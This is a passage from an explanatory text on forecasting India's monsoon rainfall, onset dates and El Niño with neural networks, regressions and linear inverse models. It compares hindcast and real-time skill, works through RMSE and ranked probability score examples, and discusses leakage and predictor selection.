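Goswami argued that trust in a network without a physical explanation has to come from its forecasts, and published predictions before each season to build a record. The table compares these predictions with the department's forecasts and with climatology. Rainfall is given as a percentage of the average, and the bottom rows give the RMSE in percentage points.

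| Year | Goswami's network | Department | Climatology | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 98 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 1996 | 95 | 96 | 100 | 103 |
| 1997 | 98 | 92 | 100 | 102 |
| 1998 | 107 | 99 | 100 | 106 |
| 1999 | 98 | 108 | 100 | 96 |
| 2000 | 91 | 99 | 100 | 92 |
| 2001 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 91 |
| 2002 | 99 | 101 | 100 | 81 |
| 2003 | 104 | 96 | 100 | 102 |
| **RMSE, 1995–2001** | 4.1 | 8.0 | 5.5 | |
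| **RMSE, 1995–2003** | 7.0 | 9.9 | 8.0 | |

The network's forecast for 2001 was a range of 95 to 97, so the table uses the midpoint. For 2003, the table shows the April forecast from the department, which raised it to 98 in July. The observed values up to 2001 come from Goswami, and the last two from the department.

Goswami used a reference average of 887 mm and the department about 880 mm, while the network's rainfall series, from a fixed set of 306 gauges, averages 852 mm. The 2002 forecast of 869 mm was 98% of Goswami's average (the published table has 99%) but 102% of the series average. The choice of series makes little difference to the comparison. Scored against the 306-gauge series, the same percentage forecasts for 1995 to 2001 have an RMSE of about 4.2, compared with 5.2 for climatology.

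Over the first seven years, the network's squared error was 45% lower than climatology's. It gained most in 1998, 2000 and 2001, when it correctly forecast a departure from the average, and did worse than climatology in 1995, 1996 and 1997. The forecasts for 1998 and 2000 were more impressive because Goswami made them two seasons ahead, before the monsoons of 1997 and 1999.

The correlation between the network's forecasts and the outcomes was 0.69 over seven years, too few to rule out luck. Seven pairs of unrelated numbers would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about 9% of the time. Including 2002 and 2003 lowers the correlation to 0.42.

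The department's forecasts were worse than climatology in both periods. The Reserve Bank of India, which needs monsoon forecasts for its economic outlook, calculated that the department's forecasts from 1995 to 2002 had an RMSE of 10.1 points and a correlation of −0.36 with observed rainfall.

### The drought of 2002

Rainfall in June and July 2002 was about 30% below average, and July's 49% deficit was the largest on record for that month. The season's total was 81% of average, whereas the network had forecast 99% and the department 101%.

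Goswami had given the forecast a margin of 3%, and the error of 18 points was six times that. The margin was the standard deviation among forecasts from networks with different settings. Like the spread of Cramer's rainfall formulas, it measured how much the models disagreed, not the uncertainty about the rain.

This season accounts for 73% of the network's squared error over the nine years. The network still had a lower RMSE than climatology, but its forecast was only one point closer to the outcome than climatology in the year when a warning would have been most useful. Goswami had written beforehand that no year in the record had been more than one standard deviation from the average, so the network's skill for large departures was unproven.

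Simple statistics gave a useful warning once the season was under way. In an article dated 25 August 2002, Gadgil and colleagues looked at earlier years with dry starts and estimated a 78% chance that the 2002 season would end with rainfall at least 10% below average. All four years with less rain in June and July than 2002 had become major droughts. The estimate came too late to guide sowing, but it did not depend on any of the 16 predictors.

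### A model that reproduced the drought afterwards

Iyengar and Raghu Kanth (2004), in *Intrinsic mode functions and a strategy for forecasting Indian monsoon rainfall*, combined a neural network with a regression, again using only past rainfall. They first separated the fast variations from the slow ones in several steps:

1. They drew one smooth curve through all the peaks in the rainfall series and another through all the valleys.
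2. They averaged the two curves and subtracted this average from the series.
3. They repeated the process, six times for the national series, until the remaining series swung evenly around zero.

The first "mode" was a fast oscillation with an average period of 2.7 years, and it accounted for about 66% of the year-to-year variance. A network with five inputs and five inner nodes predicted the next value of this mode from its previous five values. A regression with six coefficients predicted the slower remainder, and the forecast was the sum of the two. The complete model had 42 parameters, fitted to data from 1872 to 1990.

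In a test on 1991 to 2002, the model's root-mean-square error was about 3 cm, compared with about 7.4 cm for always forecasting the long-term average. For 2002, the model gave 67.5 cm of rain, and the observed total was 66.9 cm.

This is remarkably accurate for a series whose successive years are almost uncorrelated, and the decomposition may be part of the reason. A smoothed value for one year depends on the years after it. A simpler way of smoothing shows the effect:

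smoothed value for 2001 = (rainfall in 2000 + 2 × rainfall in 2001 + rainfall in 2002) ÷ 4

If the smoothed value is 87 and rainfall was 92 in both 2000 and 2001, then rainfall in 2002 was 4 × 87 − 92 − 2 × 92 = 72. A model that receives the smoothed value as an input can therefore calculate the 2002 rainfall from it and the rainfall of the two earlier years.

Iyengar and Raghu Kanth replaced the final year's smoothed value with the regression's estimate because the curves are undefined at the end of the record. But the curves a few years earlier also depend on later peaks and valleys. They state that the 2002 hindcast used only earlier data, but they do not describe repeating the decomposition for each test year without the years that followed. If they decomposed the whole record once, information about the test years could have reached the inputs.

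Their forecast for 2004 could not have this problem. It was 80.3 cm, or 94% of average, with a standard deviation of 3.3 cm (about 4 percentage points). The journal accepted the paper in April 2004 and published it online on 8 July, after the season had started. The season's rainfall was 87% of average, nearly two of the model's standard deviations below the forecast.

The forecast had the right sign, and its error of 7 points was about half that of the department, which had forecast 100%. But the real-time forecast was only a mild warning, whereas the model had come within one point for the drought it reproduced afterwards.

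Experts had disagreed about the model before the season. Jayan (2004) reports in *Perfect model* that Rajeevan, who led long-range forecasting at the department, found it hard to believe that a model could ignore conditions in the ocean and atmosphere. Iyengar replied that the rainfall record already reflects their effects.

### Why predictors stop working

Statistical forecasts assume that past relationships will continue, but some of those used to predict the monsoon have weakened or reversed. One of the most trusted predictors was the April latitude of a band of high pressure about 6 km above India. When the band lay further south than usual, the monsoon tended to be poor. The correlation between its latitude and rainfall had been strongly positive, but Frontline, an Indian magazine, reported after the 2001 season that the correlation had become slightly negative.

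The department replaced this predictor and three others in 2000. From 1958 to 1999, the four new ones had correlations with rainfall of 0.34 to 0.55 in absolute value. The next three forecasts were 99, 98 and 101, and the outcomes were 92, 92 and 81. In 2003 the department dropped ten of the 16 predictors, which Rajeevan said had been adding "noises" to the forecast, according to Down To Earth's *IMD overhauls monsoon forecast system*.

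Rajeevan proposed in 2001 that the link between the monsoon and slowly changing conditions, such as ocean temperature, strengthens and weakens over decades. He fitted a regression on five predictors to the years 1901 to 2000 and calculated its correlation with observed rainfall in moving 11-year windows. The correlation was positive from the 1960s to the 1990s, but negative in the 1930s and 1940s and again in the last years of the record.

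Rainfall also varied less from year to year in the periods of weak correlation. Rajeevan interprets this to mean that strong outside influences produce large swings that are easier to predict, and that without them the monsoon stays near normal.

Global warming may also change the relationships between predictors and the monsoon. J. Srinivasan, an atmospheric scientist at the Indian Institute of Science, told Frontline that he was not surprised to see predictors lose importance in a changing climate, and pointed to declining spring snow cover in Eurasia.

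Chance can produce the same pattern when the true relationship is constant, because a correlation calculated from 11 years of data has a standard error of about 0.3. Choosing predictors for their high past correlations makes a later decline more likely. Suppose that many candidates have a true correlation of 0.3 with rainfall. Over 42 years, their measured correlations will scatter around 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.14. If a forecaster picks those that reach 0.45, chance has probably raised their measured correlations, which will tend to fall back towards 0.3 in later years.

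According to Frontline's *Flaws in a forecast model* (2000), the department monitored more than 30 candidate predictors, and some scientists suspected that its methods had caused the weakening. Real changes and the selection of predictors could both have contributed, and a century of data is too short to separate the two reliably.

A neural network has both problems too, because its weights also come from past relationships. Sahai and colleagues also found that predictability varied from decade to decade, although their network used only rainfall as a predictor.

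### Seven decades without improvement

In 2004 the department failed to predict a drought for the second time in three years. Gadgil, Rajeevan and Nanjundiah (2005), in *Monsoon prediction*, analysed the department's forecasts from 1932 onwards and found that skill had not improved over seven decades, despite repeated changes to the models. The physics-based models run by Indian and foreign centres had not predicted the 2004 rainfall deficit either.

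The department then developed a new statistical system, which Rajeevan and colleagues described in 2006. It uses two sets of six predictors, one for the April forecast and one for the June update. Six predictors allow 63 regressions, one for each possible combination, and the forecast averages the best of them. For comparison, Rajeevan and colleagues also tried projection pursuit regression, a nonlinear method that passes weighted sums of the predictors through fitted curves, much as a neural network does.

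The linear models better predicted whether a season would fall into the lowest, middle or highest category. Their Heidke scores, which measure the share of correct forecasts beyond what chance would give, were 0.50 in April and 0.63 in June, compared with 0.44 and 0.38 for the nonlinear models.

In hindcasts for 1981 to 2004, the new models had an RMSE of 4.6 to 6.8 points, against 10.0 for climatology, and correctly indicated the droughts of 2002 and 2004. The regressions for each year were fitted only to the 23 years before it. But the test years had also been used in designing the models, since the predictors were chosen by their correlations with rainfall from 1958 to 2000, and the 23-year window by its errors in 1981 to 2004.

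The system was less accurate in real time than in hindcasts. The department introduced it in 2007, and its published forecasts through 2014 had an RMSE of 9.0 points for those issued in April and 8.3 for those issued in June. Climatology's RMSE was 10.0, the same as in the hindcast period, so the two periods were about equally hard to predict.

Pai, Suryachandra Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Performance of the operational and experimental long-range forecasts*, report hindcasts for 1981 to 2014 from a later version of the model, with an RMSE of 6.6 points for the April version and 5.6 for the June version. In 2009, a drought year, the department forecast 96% of average seasonal rainfall in its April forecast and 93% in its June forecast, but the season brought 77%. The April and June hindcasts both put 2009 in the lowest category. The predictors had changed since 2006, and the correlations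 that Pai and colleagues give for the new ones cover 1981 to 2010, which includes the drought.

The system had one clear success. In June 2015 the department forecast rainfall at 88% of the long-term average, its first forecast of a deficient monsoon, while a private company, Skymet, had predicted a normal or wet season. Rainfall was 86% of the average. A strong El Niño was already developing in June, which made the department more confident.

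From 2007 to 2022, the RMSE was 8.5 points for the April forecasts, 7.7 for the June updates and 9.1 for climatology. The forecasts had become slightly better than climatology. The department now combines statistical methods with an ensemble of climate models. For 2025 it forecast 105% in April and 106% in May, and actual rainfall was about 108%.

### An AI forecast for 2023

A group led by Saroj Mishra at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi returned to machine learning for the 2023 season. Its model used past monsoon rainfall, a measure of sea temperature in the tropical Pacific, and the state of the Indian Ocean Dipole, the changing difference in sea temperature between the western and eastern Indian Ocean. The group described the model in *Artificial intelligence predicts normal summer monsoon rainfall for India in 2023* (2024).

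The model was trained on data from 1901 to 2001 and tested on 2002 to 2022. According to India Education Diary's *AI/ML Model Developed by IIT Delhi-led Researcher*, it had a success rate of 61.9% in the test years, meaning that 13 of its 21 forecasts were within 5% of the outcome. By the department's figures, always forecasting 100% would have succeeded in 10 of those years, so the model's advantage is about three seasons. Part of that advantage may come from selection, since the group tried several models and reported the best one's forecast.

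A machine learning model forecast about 790 mm of rain for India's 2023 summer monsoon, which its developers called normal. OpenGov Asia's *AI/ML Model to Predict Monsoon Rainfall in India* (2023) reported the forecast on 19 June, less than three weeks into the season. The India Meteorological Department recorded about 820 mm, or 94% of its average of 869 mm, so the forecast was about 4% too low. Forecasting the average would have been 6% too high. The department's own forecast, 96% of average, was closer than either.

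This was a good forecast, but 2023 was a fairly easy year in which all three methods came within about 6%. The 306-gauge series averages 852 mm, so 790 mm is 7% below average. Calling the forecast "normal" leaves out its useful prediction that the season would be drier than average.

### Forecasting when the rain starts

Farmers also need to know when the rains will begin, because seeds sown too early can die in a dry spell. *Long-term Prediction of Indian Summer Monsoon Onset with Neural Networks*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, describes a network that predicts the onset about 83 days ahead. The paper defines onset by a temperature contrast in the air above the region, not by rainfall. Hindcasts for 1981 to 2022 had a root-mean-square error of 4.8 days and a correlation of 0.6 with the actual dates.

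A much simpler predictor, the average of the same temperature contrast over the first 70 days of the year, did nearly as well, with a correlation of −0.54 with the onset date. If the network's forecasts have the spread that minimizes squared error, a correlation of 0.6 and an RMSE of 4.8 days imply that onset dates have a standard deviation of 6.0 days. A regression on the 70-day average would then have an RMSE of about 5.1 days. The network's RMSE would be about 1.2 days lower than climatology's and about a third of a day lower than the regression's.

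In 2025 India's agriculture ministry, working with the University of Chicago's Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative (2025), sent 38 million farmers AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival up to four weeks ahead. In some regions the models predicted the rain's arrival 30 days ahead. They also forecast a mid-season stall that physics-based weather forecasts had not shown, and the monsoon did stall, for 20 days. Nearly half of the farmers who followed the messages said they considered them when choosing crops and sowing dates.

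Historical rainfall provides the baseline for such forecasts, but the baseline has to change as the season advances. Suppose that in 40 past years the rains reached a district before 5 June ten times, between 5 and 11 June twelve times, and later eighteen times. On 1 May, the historical chance of an onset between 5 and 11 June is 12 ÷ 40 = 30%. If the rains have not come by the start of 5 June, the ten early years no longer apply, and the chance rises to 12 ÷ 30 = 40%. A forecaster who compares an AI model only with the fixed 30% gives it credit for knowing that the early dates have passed, which farmers already know.

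The 2025 stall was a demanding test. Historical dates contain no information about a pause in a particular year, so even the updated baseline would have kept raising the chance of rain in districts still waiting for it. But neighboring districts wait for the same advancing rains, so one season provides only a few independent cases. Measuring the models' advantage over the baseline would require scoring their probabilities over many seasons outside their training data, for example with the Brier score.

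## El Niño: neural networks and linear models of the Pacific Ocean

El Niño is a warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that returns every two to seven years. Its cold counterpart is La Niña, and Indian forecasters watch for both because they affect the monsoon. Scientists call the cycle the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, or ENSO, because air pressure across the Pacific changes along with the ocean's temperature.

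Forecasters measure the cycle with the Niño 3.4 index, the average sea surface temperature anomaly in the box 5°S–5°N, 170°W–120°W. They usually average it over three months. The International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) at Columbia University collects forecasts of the index from centres around the world. IRI's *October 2026 Quick Look* (2026) counts a monthly value above +0.5 °C as El Niño conditions and one below −0.5 °C as La Niña. Events tend to start between April and June and peak between October and February.

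The index is an anomaly, so a model cannot score well just by learning the seasonal cycle, as it could with monthly rainfall in Kerala or the flow of the Nile.

### Why El Niño is predictable months ahead

Trade winds normally push warm surface water west towards Indonesia, while cold water rises along the equator in the east. If the winds weaken, warm water spreads back east and the temperature contrast across the ocean shrinks, which weakens the winds further. A small anomaly can therefore grow for months.

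An El Niño needs warm water to grow, and this water builds up below the surface beforehand. The US Climate Prediction Center's regular briefing *ENSO* (2026) reports that the upper 300 m of the equatorial Pacific hold the most heat before and during the early stages of an El Niño. In 2026 the surface of most of the equatorial Pacific was cooler than average through February, but the water below had been warming since mid-December.

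Forecasts made between February and May are less accurate than those made between June and December, a drop that forecasters call the spring predictability barrier. Anomalies are often small in the northern spring, and a few weeks of unusual wind can determine whether they grow.

### The linear inverse model

The simplest model of the index has one variable, which decays towards zero while unpredictable weather pushes it up or down:

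next month's anomaly = 0.9 × this month's anomaly + random forcing

The best forecast leaves out the random forcing because its average is zero. If the anomaly is 2.0 °C now, the forecast is 1.8 °C after one month, 2.0 × 0.9^6 = 1.06 °C after six months and 0.56 °C after a year.

If the index has a standard deviation of 1 °C, the standard deviation of the monthly forcing must be √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44 °C. The effects of the forcing accumulate, so the forecast's RMSE grows from 0.44 °C after one month to 0.85 °C after six and 0.96 °C after twelve, close to climatology's RMSE of 1 °C. The correlation between forecast and outcome is 0.53 after six months and 0.28 after twelve.

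This model can only forecast that an anomaly will fade. If the index is zero today, the forecast is zero for every later month, so it can never predict the start of an El Niño.

The linear inverse model extends the idea to many variables. Modellers build it in three steps:

1. They describe each monthly map of the ocean as a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns, chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. The state x of the ocean is then a short list of weights, one for each pattern.
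2. They estimate a matrix G that turns this month's state into the best linear forecast of next month's. The formula is G = C(1) × C(0)⁻¹, where C(0) holds the covariances between the weights in the same month and C(1) those between one month's weights and the next month's. With one variable, G is a single number, 0.9 in the example.
3. They apply the matrix repeatedly. The forecast for n months ahead is Gⁿx.

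An invented model with two variables shows what the matrix adds. Let T be the surface temperature anomaly in the Niño 3.4 box and H the heat below the surface, both in standard deviations, with a step of three months:

next T = 0.8 × T + 0.4 × H

next H = 0.9 × H − 0.3 × T

Suppose that the surface is at its average temperature but the water below is unusually warm, so T = 0 and H = 1.

| Months ahead | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
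|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| H | 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.13 | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.45 | −0.49 |

The model forecasts a warm event that peaks after about a year, drains heat from below the surface and turns into a cold event after two years. Each equation is linear, but together they produce a cycle of about four years.

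A linear model with 15 patterns has a matrix of 225 numbers, far fewer parameters than most neural networks have. A clear weakness is that its El Niños and La Niñas are mirror images, because doubling the starting anomalies doubles the forecast and reversing their signs reverses it. In reality, the strongest El Niños are larger than the strongest La Niñas.

Some versions estimate a separate matrix for each calendar month, so that anomalies can grow faster in some seasons than in others. The University of Hawaii Sea Level Center runs one of these in real time, described in its *El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO) research forecast*. It uses patterns of surface temperature and sea level. Sea level is higher where the water below is warm, because warm water expands.

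### Early neural networks against linear methods

In *Forecasting the equatorial Pacific sea surface temperatures by neural network models*, Tangang, Hsieh and Tang (1997) gave their networks seven wind patterns from each of four seasons and the latest value of the index. They trained the networks on data from 1952 to 1981 and tested them on data from 1982 to 1992. Six months ahead, the networks forecast about as well as other El Niño models. The researchers suggested that the link between wind and temperature became more nonlinear at longer lead times, which would favour a network.

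In *Skill comparisons between neural networks and canonical correlation analysis in predicting the equatorial Pacific sea surface temperatures*, Tang, Hsieh and colleagues (2000) compared neural networks with two linear methods, ordinary regression and canonical correlation analysis. Canonical correlation analysis finds pairs of patterns, one in the predictors and one in the quantity to be forecast, that rise and fall together as closely as possible. The differences in cross-validated skill were not statistically significant. Tang and colleagues concluded that the equatorial Pacific behaves almost linearly from season to season.

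Later comparisons often had similar results. Ross (2008), in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Methods in Climate Data Analysis*, used a neural network to look for curved patterns in Pacific temperatures and found that it added no information beyond the usual linear patterns. *Optimal model-free prediction from multivariate time series* (2015) forecast the Niño 3.4 index with nearest neighbours and with a linear regression on past values. The regression had significantly lower errors, as the linear model did for the Nile.

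Nonlinear models have also had some success. *Discovery of a Phenomenological Dynamical Model for Predicting the El Niño-Southern Oscillation* (2017) fitted a compact nonlinear equation to the index and found it more accurate than a linear version, though the linear version did reasonably well over short intervals.

Noteboom, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *Using Network Theory and Machine Learning to predict El Niño*, found that a hybrid model built around a neural network had lower errors in its four-month forecasts than CFSv2, a US physics-based model, had in its three-month forecasts. But the hybrid's 12-month forecasts were better than its six-month ones. Errors normally grow with lead time, so luck probably contributed, either in the test years or in the choice of a different network and inputs for each lead time.

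### A network trained on simulated El Niños

Records of global ocean temperature start in 1871, so there are fewer than 150 examples for each calendar month. In *Deep learning for multi-year ENSO forecasts*, Ham, Kim and Luo (2019) addressed this shortage with transfer learning, training a network first on climate simulations and then on observations.

Their convolutional network takes six maps as input, one of surface temperature and one of upper-ocean heat for each of the latest three months. The maps cover the globe from 55°S to 60°N on a 5° grid, which gives 10,368 numbers. A filter, a small grid of weights, slides across the maps and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so it can recognise a warm patch even if the patch lies a little further east than usual. The network has three layers of filters, and between them it keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. The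 last layer feeds 30 or 50 ordinary nodes, which feed a single output.

Each network forecasts the index for one season at one lead time, so 23 leads and 12 seasons require 276 sets of networks. Ham and colleagues averaged the forecasts from four network designs, which had 117,511 to 319,851 parameters each.

They used the data in this order:

- simulations from 21 climate models, which gave 2,961 examples for each target month, for 700 epochs
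- a reanalysis of the ocean from 1871 to 1973, which gave 103 examples, for 20 epochs
- a test on 1984 to 2017, after a ten-year gap to keep the ocean's memory from linking the training and test periods.

At leads longer than six months, the network's forecasts correlated more strongly with the observed index than those of any physics-based system compared. The network's correlation stayed above 0.5 for leads of up to 17 months, while that of SINTEX-F, a leading physics-based system, was 0.37 at 17 months. SINTEX-F was the only physics-based system available for comparison beyond 12 months.

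| Forecast for the test years | Convolutional network | Older type of network | SINTEX-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation for December–February, 18 months ahead | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Longest lead with a correlation above 0.5 for May–July | 11 months | shown only in a chart | 4 months |

The older type of network also trained on the simulations, but it received a few summary patterns instead of full maps. The gain from 0.52 to 0.64 therefore reflects the design and inputs, not the simulated data. The older network's skill varied a lot with the set of patterns used, and Ham and colleagues reported the best of the several sets they tried. They did not test a linear inverse model.

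A correlation of 0.5 is modest, since it reduces the RMSE by at most 13% compared with climatology. A correlation of 0.64 reduces it by at most 23%. The test also contains only 34 winters. Even if they were independent, a measured correlation of 0.64 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.80, which includes the scores of both competitors. The published error bars come from resampling the trained networks, not the years, so they show how much the score depends on random differences between networks but not on which El Niños happened to occur.

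The scores may also overstate the network's real-time skill. The correlation formula subtracts the average forecast and observation over the test years, which a forecaster in 1990 could not have known. Squire and Risbey (2020) warn in *Towards onset* that many hindcasts overestimate attainable skill for this reason, and that models can rank differently in real-time forecasts.

### What simulations add and what they get wrong

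Climate models simulate El Niños from physical equations, at times unrelated to real events. Twenty-one simulations therefore provide many more El Niños than the observational record, including combinations of winds and ocean heat that never occurred between 1871 and 1973. The simulations reduce the risk of overfitting but do not remove it, because even the smallest network has about 40 parameters for each simulated example, compared with about 1,140 for each observed one.

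The network also learns the simulations' errors. Many climate models extend El Niño's warming too far west or produce events that are too regular. Averaging over 21 models cancels errors that differ between them, but not those they share.

Ham and colleagues used the observations to correct these errors in a second stage of training. The first stage takes about 5,600 training steps, with 400 examples in each batch. If they kept the same batch size, the 103 observed examples fit into one batch, and the second stage takes only 20 steps. The short second stage limits overfitting to the observations, but it also leaves the weights fairly close to those learned from simulations.

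Ham and colleagues used a separate network to predict whether an El Niño's warming would be greatest in the central Pacific, the eastern Pacific or a mixture of the two. They trained it only on 872 simulated events, with no correction, because the El Niños from 1871 to 1973 were all of one type. It was right 66.7% of the time in the test years. Random guessing would be right between 12.5% and 62.5% of the time in 95% of trials, so the result is significant, but only narrowly.

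### How much skill is possible?

In *Are we near the predictability limit of tropical Indo-Pacific sea surface temperatures?* (2017), Newman and Sardeshmukh compared eight North American physics-based models with a linear inverse model that used surface temperature, sea level and wind. The linear model's skill was close to that of the physics-based models, despite the decades of work on them, and both were only slightly below the estimated limit. They concluded that there was little room for improvement in most regions, except the western equatorial Pacific.

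The linear model itself provides the limit. It divides the future variation into a signal, which the current state determines, and noise from later random forcing. The highest correlation to expect is

√(signal variance ÷ (signal variance + noise variance))

In the one-variable example, the signal variance after six months is 0.9^12 = 0.28 and the noise variance is 0.72. The limit is √0.28 = 0.53, the same as the correlation of the forecast.

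This limit applies to forecasters who know only the variables in the model, and only if the ocean behaves linearly. A nonlinear model, or one that uses other oceans, could in principle do better. Ham and colleagues found that their network's forecast of the 1997–98 El Niño relied on signals 18 months earlier in the Indian Ocean and subtropical Atlantic as well as the western Pacific. The network's largest gains were also at leads of more than a year, beyond the range of the physics-based forecasts in the North American set.

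Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached similar lead times with a small set of equations in *Explainable El Niño predictability from climate mode interactions*. They started from the recharge oscillator, a model with two variables, surface temperature in the eastern Pacific and heat stored along the equator. Heat builds up before an El Niño (the recharge) and drains away during it. The two-variable example above is a linear recharge oscillator in steps of three months.

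The extended version lets its coefficients vary with the season, adds nonlinear terms and links the Pacific to temperature patterns in other oceans. Its forecasts were skilful up to 16 to 18 months ahead, better than those of the physics-based models and comparable with those of the best neural networks. Modellers can also remove the links to one ocean, rerun the forecast and measure how much skill that ocean contributed, which is harder to do reliably with a neural network.

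The result suggests that much of the networks' advantage at long lead times comes from a few slow signals outside the tropical Pacific, rather than from complicated patterns that only a large network can represent. But the scores come from hindcasts, and the modellers knew the historical record when they chose which oceans and nonlinear terms to include.

*Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (2025) cites earlier work in which a method designed for small data sets predicted El Niño, La Niña or neutral conditions at least as accurately as deep networks, with orders of magnitude fewer parameters.

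### Real-time forecasts from 2002 to 2023

*Real-time ENSO forecast skill evaluated over the last two decades* (Ehsan, L'Heureux and colleagues, 2024) scored the forecasts that IRI had collected since 2002. The US climate agency NOAA summarises the results in *How good have models been at predicting ENSO in the 21st century?*. Physics-based and statistical models did about equally well in forecasts issued in summer and autumn, but the skill of the statistical models dropped much more sharply in forecasts issued just before or during spring.

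The start of an event was hardest to predict. Physics-based models correctly forecast the onset of El Niño more than about 60% of the time up to three seasons ahead, and 30 to 40% of the time at longer lead times. Statistical models did worse, and their accuracy for La Niña was zero at most lead times.

These results provide little evidence about modern neural networks. The collection has included a small neural network from the University of British Columbia since its early years, but newer machine-learning models joined only towards the end of the period. *Entropic learning* notes that another deep-learning model joined in March 2025. The sample of events is also small, and some are harder to predict than others. EconoTimes' *Study Finds La Niña Starts Improve One-Year ENSO Forecast Skill* reports an October 2026 study of more than 7,500 past forecasts, which found that year-ahead forecasts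 were more reliable when they started from La Niña conditions than from neutral ones.

### The El Niño of 2026

Linear models still produce useful forecasts. The Center for Climatic Research at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reports that its linear inverse model with seasonal matrices forecast the 2023–24 El Niño almost exactly, nearly a year ahead. Not every statistical forecast has done as well. *Climate network and complexity approach predict neutral ENSO event for 2025* (2025) forecast neutral conditions, but by January 2026 the Pacific was in a La Niña state, though it may have been too weak or brief to count as an event.

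The next El Niño was far stronger than the last. IRI calculates its odds by giving all the models equal weight in an average and placing a bell curve around it, with a width based on past skill. The table shows the chance of El Niño in the seasons from mid-2026 onward, as published in IRI's *January 2026 Quick Look* (2026) and the February, March, April and June editions.

| Forecast issued | Chance of El Niño |
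|---|---|
| January | 48–51% |
| February | 58–61% |
| March | 72–80% |
| April | 88–94% |
| June | 97–100% |

The April odds were already high, but the forecasters advised caution because the spring barrier had not passed. The index had been only 0.03 °C in March.

The models were less successful at predicting the El Niño's strength. The Wisconsin model's April forecast had the index peaking near 2.8 °C around December, but it reached 2.84 °C in September and was still rising. In June, most physics-based models forecast more than 2.0 °C for July to September, and the statistical models forecast less. The observed value was 2.46 °C, so the physics-based models were closer as a group.

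By July, the physics-based models were forecasting an El Niño well above the historical range. *The Strongest El Niño Ever* (Hausfather, 2026) combined 667 simulations from 14 of these models and found a median peak of 3.6 °C; the previous record was 2.75 °C, in 2015–16. In October, IRI's 27 models averaged about 3.5 °C for the last months of the year, and the World Meteorological Organization's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for November-December-January 2026* (2026) gave 3.8 °C for November to January, based on the organization's own set of models.

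IRI's discussions group neural networks with the other statistical models, so they do not show whether the networks forecast the strength better than linear models did. The event is a demanding test for both. A linear model scales up its forecast in proportion to the starting anomalies, even if the real ocean responds less or more strongly at such extremes. The network of Ham and colleagues passes its last inner nodes through tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, so its forecast has a fixed maximum. This maximum may be far above any plausible El Niño, but the response can flatten well before it. Simulated events help if some are stronger than any observed.

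### Forecasting in a warmer ocean

Part of a high Niño 3.4 value now comes from the general warming of the tropics, because the index measures temperature against a fixed period, currently 1991 to 2020 for IRI. The Climate Prediction Center therefore uses a relative index, which subtracts the average anomaly of the whole tropics and rescales the result. The relative index was 2.0 °C for August to October 2026. IRI's index was 2.52 °C in August, 2.84 °C in September and 3.3 °C in a mid-October week, which suggests an average of nearly 2.9 °C for the same months. Some of the gap arises because the two indices use different temperature data.

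The choice of index affects whether 2026 sets a record. The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* of 12 November 2026 gave about a 60% chance of a record on the relative index. Hausfather's July estimate, from physics-based models and an index measured against each era's own average, was about 90%.

A warming ocean can also make a network look better than it is. In *Long-Range Seasonal Forecasting of 2m-Temperature with Machine Learning*, Vos, Gritzman and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 1979 to 2007 and compared their air temperature forecasts for 2013 to 2020 with the climatology of 1981 to 2010. In Panama City, a convolutional network had a higher correlation than climatology for leads of up to about 30 weeks, but at low-latitude sites its RMSE was lower at almost every lead up to 52 weeks. A constant offset in the climatology would raise its RMSE without changing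 its correlation, so the network may have gained partly by forecasting a warmer average than the outdated climatology. In Perth, where climatology had a correlation of about 0.93, neither of their networks learned anything useful beyond the annual cycle.

The tests of Ham and colleagues' network and the LatENSO system hold out whole decades, which is stricter than holding out single years. Neither set of test years includes an El Niño as strong as the one forecast for 2026, so the tests cannot show how the models behave beyond the record.

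IRI's archive will allow that comparison once the event is over, because it contains every model's forecasts from each month. IRI never changes its published probabilities, but it replaces a model's figures if the developers later report an error, so a strict evaluation would need the original files.

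## Rainfall and temperature from two weeks to a season ahead

Forecasters can predict El Niño months ahead because the ocean changes slowly. Rain and air temperature over land change much faster and depend only weakly on the ocean, so forecasts of them beyond two weeks are far less accurate.

*AIFS-SUBS* (2026), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), explains why forecasts at this range are difficult. After about two weeks, most of the information in the starting weather is lost, while the influence of the ocean and land surface is still weak. Much of the remaining skill comes from a few large patterns. One is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of storms that moves east around the tropics over one to two months. Another is sudden stratospheric warming, when the air high above the pole warms abruptly and often alters the weather below for weeks. Such events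 occur only a few times a year, so a model has few examples to learn from.

Errors also build up because the models forecast in many short steps. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* that small errors in each step add up to large systematic ones over several weeks. Rainfall forecasts are affected most, because rainfall varies sharply from place to place and depends on many parts of the model.

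### Forecasts by category and the ranked probability skill score

At this range, forecasters usually give the chances of several categories instead of a single amount. To define fifths, they divide the historical values for a place and time of year into five equal groups, from driest to wettest. Climatology gives each fifth a 20% chance.

The ranked probability score compares cumulative probabilities, meaning the chance of being in a given category or any lower one:

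score = sum over the categories of (cumulative forecast − cumulative outcome)²

Suppose that a forecast leans towards wet conditions and the week turns out to be in the fourth fifth.

| | Driest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Wettest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Forecast, cumulative | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Climatology, cumulative | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
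| Outcome, cumulative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The forecast scores 0.10² + 0.25² + 0.45² + 0.30² = 0.365, and climatology scores 0.60. The ranked probability skill score is then

1 − 0.365 ÷ 0.60 = 0.39

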